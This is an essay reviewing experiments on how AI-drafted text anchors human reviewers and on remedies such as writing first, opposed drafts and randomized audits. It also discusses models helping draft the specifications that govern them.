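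The researcher noticed that people wanted models to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed. So human drafting revealed something that checking the model's proposals might not have. OpenAI also tried two automated methods, one using large batches of conversations and the other taking one at a time, and their proposals overlapped considerably. This overlap is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be, because both methods looked for disagreements with the same Ranker. OpenAI warns that the results depend on the Ranker's reading of the Spec, which earlier training has probably influenced.

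The 80 percent agreement also does not show that the public approved the rules. Participants chose among model-written responses to prompts that OpenAI had selected, so they had little opportunity to raise subjects the prompts left out. OpenAI lists as a limitation that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that people from many departments approve the final updates. This may bring in varied knowledge that a single reviewer lacks. But the account doesn't mention whether contributors used models to draft their text. Outsiders can compare published versions of the Spec, but that doesn't show how a passage changed before its release. We therefore can't tell whether there was an AI draft, or calculate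 what share of its slant the final text retained.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is the clearest case of a model helping to write its own rules. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, was its main author. The acknowledgments credit several Claude models with commenting on drafts and, in many cases, providing first-draft text for the human authors, but don't identify that text. Anthropic does not appear to have published an edit history, so outsiders can't tell how much of the models' text the human authors kept.

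### When the drafting model has to follow the result

A model that drafts rules for AI may be writing rules for itself or its successors, unlike a model that drafts a city's noise limit. Cities often bar a council member from voting on matters that affect her own land, even if nobody doubts her honesty, because her position could affect her judgment in ways that neither she nor her colleagues would notice. The same caution makes sense for a model, even without assuming that it has interests or intends to protect them.

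Ordinary training would be enough to cause the problem. Suppose a company has trained a model to be helpful and now asks it to draft a rule on risky requests. The model writes, "The assistant should help unless there is clear evidence that the user intends harm." That sounds reasonable, but "clear evidence" is a demanding standard, and a reviewer might have preferred "good reason to suspect". The draft repeats a preference from the model's training, and if the reviewer leaves it in, the next model will learn it from the rule. A model trained to be overly cautious could slant the rule the other way.

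Whether the slant grows over several rounds depends on how much training strengthens it and how much review removes. If training multiplies a slant in the rules by a factor a, and people retain a share s of the new model's slant when they edit its next draft, each round multiplies the slant by a × s. With s = 0.37, the slant grows only if a is greater than about 2.7. In the experiment with faces, the algorithm made the human bias about five times as large, and the next participants took on about 0.42 of the algorithm's bias. The product is about 2, which shows that a bias can grow even when people adopt less than half of it. Those figures come from an image classifier and noisy answers, and nobody seems to have measured a for language models trained on written rules.

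An independent reviewer is also harder to find. An official who doubts a data center draft can ask a different model, a neighboring city or an engineer. But if a company asks its own model whether a rule for that model is fair, the same training that influenced the draft will influence the answer. More rounds of such review would not remove the shared slant, just as adding people who have all read the original draft would not.

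The model is still worth involving because it may point out that two rules conflict or describe a situation in which a rule gives an odd result. People can check such comments by working through the example. Letting the model write the first draft is riskier, because the draft also determines which questions reviewers start with.

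## Ways to keep the reviewer's judgment independent of the draft

If the draft shapes which questions reviewers start with, an obvious remedy is to have them write down their own questions before reading it. Other remedies change how people edit, or bring in someone else afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on officials editing a slanted rule. The closest experiments mostly measured what people wrote or how well they made decisions that had a correct answer, and very few measured opinions.

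### Before the reviewer sees the draft

Before reading the AI draft, a reviewer could spend half an hour writing down the rule's aim, the main choices it involves and the limits she would set, or she could write a short draft of her own. One participant told Bhat and colleagues, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." A reviewer who has written down her own figure for a limit already has a default when she sees the AI's suggestion.

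Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept a recommendation. The term comes from medicine, where a checklist or a pause can interrupt a hasty diagnosis. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. Methods include making people decide first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it. People found the most effective methods the most frustrating. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgments.

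Even people who answer first may give the AI's answer a lot of weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own numerical estimates and then saw an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway towards it (0.51 of the distance), whether or not this made their estimate more accurate. If reviewers treated a draft in the same way, their final figure would be

$$
\text{final figure} = (1 - w) \times \text{own figure} + w \times \text{draft's figure}
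$$

With w = 0.51, a reviewer who wrote down 600 feet and then read a draft proposing 300 would settle on about 447. If reviewers were randomly assigned to two groups with opposed drafts, the share of the drafts' slant they retained would equal w, or about half. The pathology figure doesn't show whether estimating first helped, because w can only be calculated for people who have made a first estimate. Some of the shift from people's first estimates may also have been reasonable.

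*To Self-Persuade or be Persuaded* (Krsek, Wenzel and colleagues, 2022) is sometimes taken as evidence that writing first protects people from suggestions. In the experiment, 104 Facebook users chose 14 privacy and security settings. For half of the settings, they first wrote at least a sentence about how their choice would affect them. They then saw a setting recommended by experts or by most people, Facebook's default, or no suggestion.

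The abstract says that writing made people less likely to accept suggestions, but the paper's regressions support this only weakly. Writing roughly halved the odds of choosing the experts' setting even among people who had seen no suggestion, and the drop was not significantly larger among people who had seen one. Writing also had no detectable effect on how often people chose Facebook's default. So writing changed people's choices, but there is little evidence that it made them resist advice in particular.

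Those choices weren't necessarily better, since the experts' advice was probably sound. Trudeau, Sinclair and Smith, in *The Effects of Introspection on Creating Privacy Policy*, likewise found that people who analyzed their own privacy policy for a social network made worse decisions about it. So a reviewer may do better to note her aims and limits briefly than to defend them at length.

The best evidence on complete drafts comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,501 people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model then wrote its own version of the paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

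After writing their own paragraph, participants changed the model's version only 23 percent of the time, and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. But readers who didn't know how each paragraph had been written found the AI-assisted ones more politically extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Writing down their opinion first did not lead most participants to correct the model's version of it. Everyone wrote first, so we can't tell whether they would have edited even less otherwise.

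The model's input made a larger difference. Readers' impressions of the writer shifted by about 10 points on average when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons, and by 5 to 6 points when it had the writer's whole paragraph. So a reviewer's own short draft may help more if she gives it to the model than if she keeps it for comparison.

Writing first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents about a civic decision and asked them to write a reasoned essay. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot at different stages. The table shows their average scores, which mainly reflect how many valid arguments they drew from the documents.

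| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who started alone and got the chatbot late scored lowest. Among people given 30 minutes, those who started alone tended to score higher, although no single difference between the groups was statistically significant. The scores measure the quality of reasoning, not slant. Still, if a city gives a reviewer 10 minutes for an ordinance, having her spend five of them writing her own draft probably won't improve the result.

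### While the reviewer edits

Another remedy is to ask the model for two drafts that argue opposite sides. If one draft sets a buffer of 300 feet and the other 700, the reviewer will almost certainly notice that the distance is a choice. No experiment seems to have tested this on rules. In the 30-minute version of the essay task, people who used the chatbot only at the end made about as many arguments as people who never used it, but their essays were less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot supplied arguments for the other side. But those people had already formed a view before using it, and a reviewer who starts with two drafts may not have.

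Showing a reviewer two opposed drafts creates a new anchor, the midpoint between them. If one draft proposes 300 feet and the other 700, the reviewer may settle on 500 because it looks fair. Changing the first draft to 100 feet moves the midpoint to 400, so whoever writes the drafting instructions can influence the compromise without hiding anything. Two drafts from one model may also leave out the same subjects.

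There is better evidence for listing the draft's policy choices and requiring a written reason for each. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 university students who had written proposals for analyzing educational data. GPT-4.1 gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. For example, one cited an invented theory and another recommended irrelevant data. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, but only half had to explain every decision.

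Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent among students who decided one by one without giving reasons. The two groups accepted sound suggestions about as often (86 and 81 percent). A third group could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32 percent did. Among those who decided one by one without giving reasons, 31 percent also accepted everything. So breaking a draft into separate choices may do little unless the reviewer also has to explain them.

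Requiring reasons raised the median time for the eight decisions from two minutes to five among students who didn't accept everything. Many reasons were thin, such as "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable", and students still accepted two in five flawed suggestions. The flaws were mistakes an informed person could spot, so the experiment doesn't show that giving reasons helps people contest a defensible but one-sided choice.

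It also did not measure opinions, and the remedy could backfire by changing them. Students in the induced-compliance experiments moved towards a policy after writing arguments for it. An official who has to justify a 300-foot buffer might likewise persuade herself that it is right. To reduce that risk, the form could ask her to name the best alternative and explain why she rejected it.

A reviewer also needs to look for what the draft leaves out. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They showed 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, and the plan for reorganizing a city council's minutes lacked an essential step. Some participants had to say what the AI had assumed, some had to imagine that a key step failed or changed,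 some did both, and a control group did neither.

The group that looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than the group that imagined changes, but not significantly fewer than the control group. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the control group. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions reduces overreliance therefore has weak support. The experiment also wasn't designed to compare types of error, so it can't show whether either question helps people find omissions.

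A search for missing provisions probably works better with material from outside the draft, such as residents' complaints, a neighboring city's rule, or a call to the person who will enforce the proposed rule. But reviewers may add every subject they find, and the rule may grow longer without getting better.

### Describing the assistant's values

An institution could tell reviewers which views its assistant tends to express, instead of giving a general warning. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this with 149 people in India and the United States. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey and presented its answers as bar charts, for instance of how important it rated family, work and religion. Participants then wrote about subjects such as a favorite food or holiday, with inline suggestions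 from the same model.

Among people who saw only the charts before writing, 24 percent of the final text came from the model, compared with 36 percent among people who saw no charts. Their essays were also less alike. The reduction was not statistically significant in two other groups, who answered the same questions about themselves before seeing the model's answers, so there is reason to be cautious about combining this remedy with writing down one's own views first.

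The result seems to conflict with *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, where warnings didn't reduce the shift in opinions. People who were warned learned only that the assistant was biased, whereas the charts showed particular positions. The experiments also measured different things. Gao and colleagues counted how much of the model's text people kept, and did not ask whether their opinions had changed. Since opinions can shift even in people who accept no suggestions, someone could use less of a model's text and still be persuaded by it.

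Specific warnings aren't always enough either. In a follow-up with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues told some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. This had no reliable effect on how often people edited the model's paragraph or preferred it to their own. The charts may have worked for another reason, since most of the suggestions in the chart experiment were neutral on the values shown. Perhaps the charts reminded people to write something personal, which matters more when describing a favorite holiday than when editing a zoning rule.

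### After editing

Disclosing that AI wrote a draft helps people who read the rule later more than it helps the editor, who usually knows already. A council member who learns that a model proposed an inspection fee can ask who checked it. A resident or a court can request the prompts, and a neighboring city can find out whether the rule reflects anyone's experience before copying it.

Those readers have reason to want the information. Röttger and colleagues also found that when the AI had distorted a writer's views more, readers trusted the AI-assisted writer more and found the AI writing more persuasive. The researchers did not test whether disclosure would reduce these effects. Disclosure may also lead some readers to dismiss a good rule because a model drafted it.

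Outsiders would learn more from a published edit history than from a label. The history could include the prompts, the sources someone pasted in, the first draft and every later version. Readers could then see that a $50 fee had been in the text from the start, but they would also need the reasons for each choice to see whether anyone had thought about it. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who require students to keep a "decision log" with 50 to 75 words on why they used or rejected each piece of AI output. A city could publish something similar, but staff might respond by making cosmetic edits, or by drafting on private accounts that leave no public record. Nobody seems to have tested whether publication improves review.

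A reviewer who hasn't seen the draft offers a more direct check. Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a procedure in which a person and an AI each make a judgment without seeing the other's. If they agree, that judgment stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, which covered tasks such as medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this was more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice. Berger attributes this to people not being good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

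These decisions had correct answers, so the procedure needs to change for rules. Agreement between a reviewer and a model on a distance would not make it right, but disagreement would show the council that it has a choice to make. The reviewer must not have discussed the draft with its editor, who could pass on its slant. The procedure also takes a second person's time, and in a small city nobody else may know the subject.

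### One rule from start to finish

Suppose a city wants to regulate short-term rentals of homes to visitors, and a planner will edit an ordinance drafted by a chatbot. Before she opens the chatbot, she writes that the ordinance's aim is to keep homes available for residents. She also lists the policy questions she expects the ordinance to cover, with her own answers.

A colleague then gives the model the planner's notes and asks for two drafts, one making the best case for owners and the other for residents. He labels each draft with the side it takes. Meanwhile, a housing officer who has seen neither the drafts nor the notes answers the question "What should this ordinance decide, and how?"

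| Choice | Planner's notes | Draft for owners | Draft for residents | Housing officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum nights a year | 90 | 180 | 60 | 90 |
| Annual license fee | $150 | $50 | $400 | $150 |
| Who grants exemptions | Planning commission | City manager | Nobody | Planning commission |
| Maximum number of guests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Two per bedroom |

The planner goes through the table before she edits any prose. In the draft for owners, she finds an argument she hadn't considered, that some teachers leave town all summer and also travel at other holidays, so she raises the limit to 120 nights. She records that reason and the case for staying at 90. She keeps the $150 fee because it covers one inspection, and leaves exemptions to the planning commission because its meetings are public.

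She sees the housing officer's answers only after that. The officer has dealt with overcrowded rentals, and the planner adds a limit on guests that neither she nor the model had included. The planner and the officer still disagree about the number of nights, so they give the council both figures and their reasons, and the council can also choose a different number. The city publishes the prompts, both drafts, the table and the final text before the hearing.

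This procedure combines several remedies that researchers have tested only separately, if at all. It also takes more work than editing one draft, so a city might reserve it for rules that set fees, limits or powers.

### A randomized audit of review

An institution could test whether its reviewers remove slant by giving them a practice rule and randomly assigning each one to a draft that leans one way, a draft that leans the other way, or no draft. Jakesch and colleagues used a similar design for inline suggestions. The reviewers should have the same time and sources as for a real rule. They should know they are in an audit, but not which drafts it is comparing.

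The drafts should also be about as slanted as the ones the institution normally receives. Editors probably correct extreme drafts more fully, so using them would make review look more effective than it is.

Judges who don't know which draft a reviewer received then score the final texts. They can record the numbers in each text, rate how far it favors owners or residents, and check it against a list of subjects drawn up beforehand. At least two judges should score each text so the institution can see how often they agree.

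Suppose the draft for owners allows 180 nights and the draft for residents allows 60. After review, the rules average 126 nights in the first group, 90 in the second and 96 in the group without a draft. The gap between the first two groups is 36 nights, compared with 120 between their drafts, so the share retained is 0.30. The draft for owners moved its reviewers 30 nights from the unaided average, while the draft for residents moved them only 6. The judges also find that 12 of the 20 people without a draft limited the number of guests, compared with 5 of the 40 who had one, so both drafts apparently led people to overlook guest limits.

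Several weeks later, all the reviewers answer a survey on how many nights they think a city should allow, with no reminder of the drafts. If the two groups' answers average 108 and 102, their opinions differ by 6 nights, much less than the 36-night gap between their texts. Most of the draft's influence would then be anchoring. If the answers were still 36 nights apart, the result would point to latent persuasion. Surveying the reviewers right after editing as well would show how much of any shift had faded by the later survey.

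Twenty reviewers per group are too few for a firm conclusion. If the final limits within each group have a standard deviation of 40 nights, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.09 to 0.51. With 80 per group, it would run from about 0.20 to 0.40. Few cities have that many reviewers, but cities could run the audit together or have each reviewer edit several rules with different slants.

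Before the audit, the institution should decide how much influence it can accept. If the drafts' limits are 120 nights apart, a share of 0.2 means that the choice of draft still moves the final limit by 24 nights. If that is the most the city will tolerate, the whole confidence interval should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. With 80 reviewers per group, this requires a measured share within about 0.1 of zero. A result that isn't significantly different from zero would not be enough, because a small audit can easily miss a large effect.

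Before relying on review, the institution would also need to find that people with a draft cover important subjects about as often as people without one, and that the two groups' opinions differ little in the later survey. If the reviewers pass, the institution would be justified in relying on them for similar rules, with a similar model and a similar amount of time. If they fail, it could repeat the audit with half of each group writing down their own limits first, to learn whether that remedy is worth the time.
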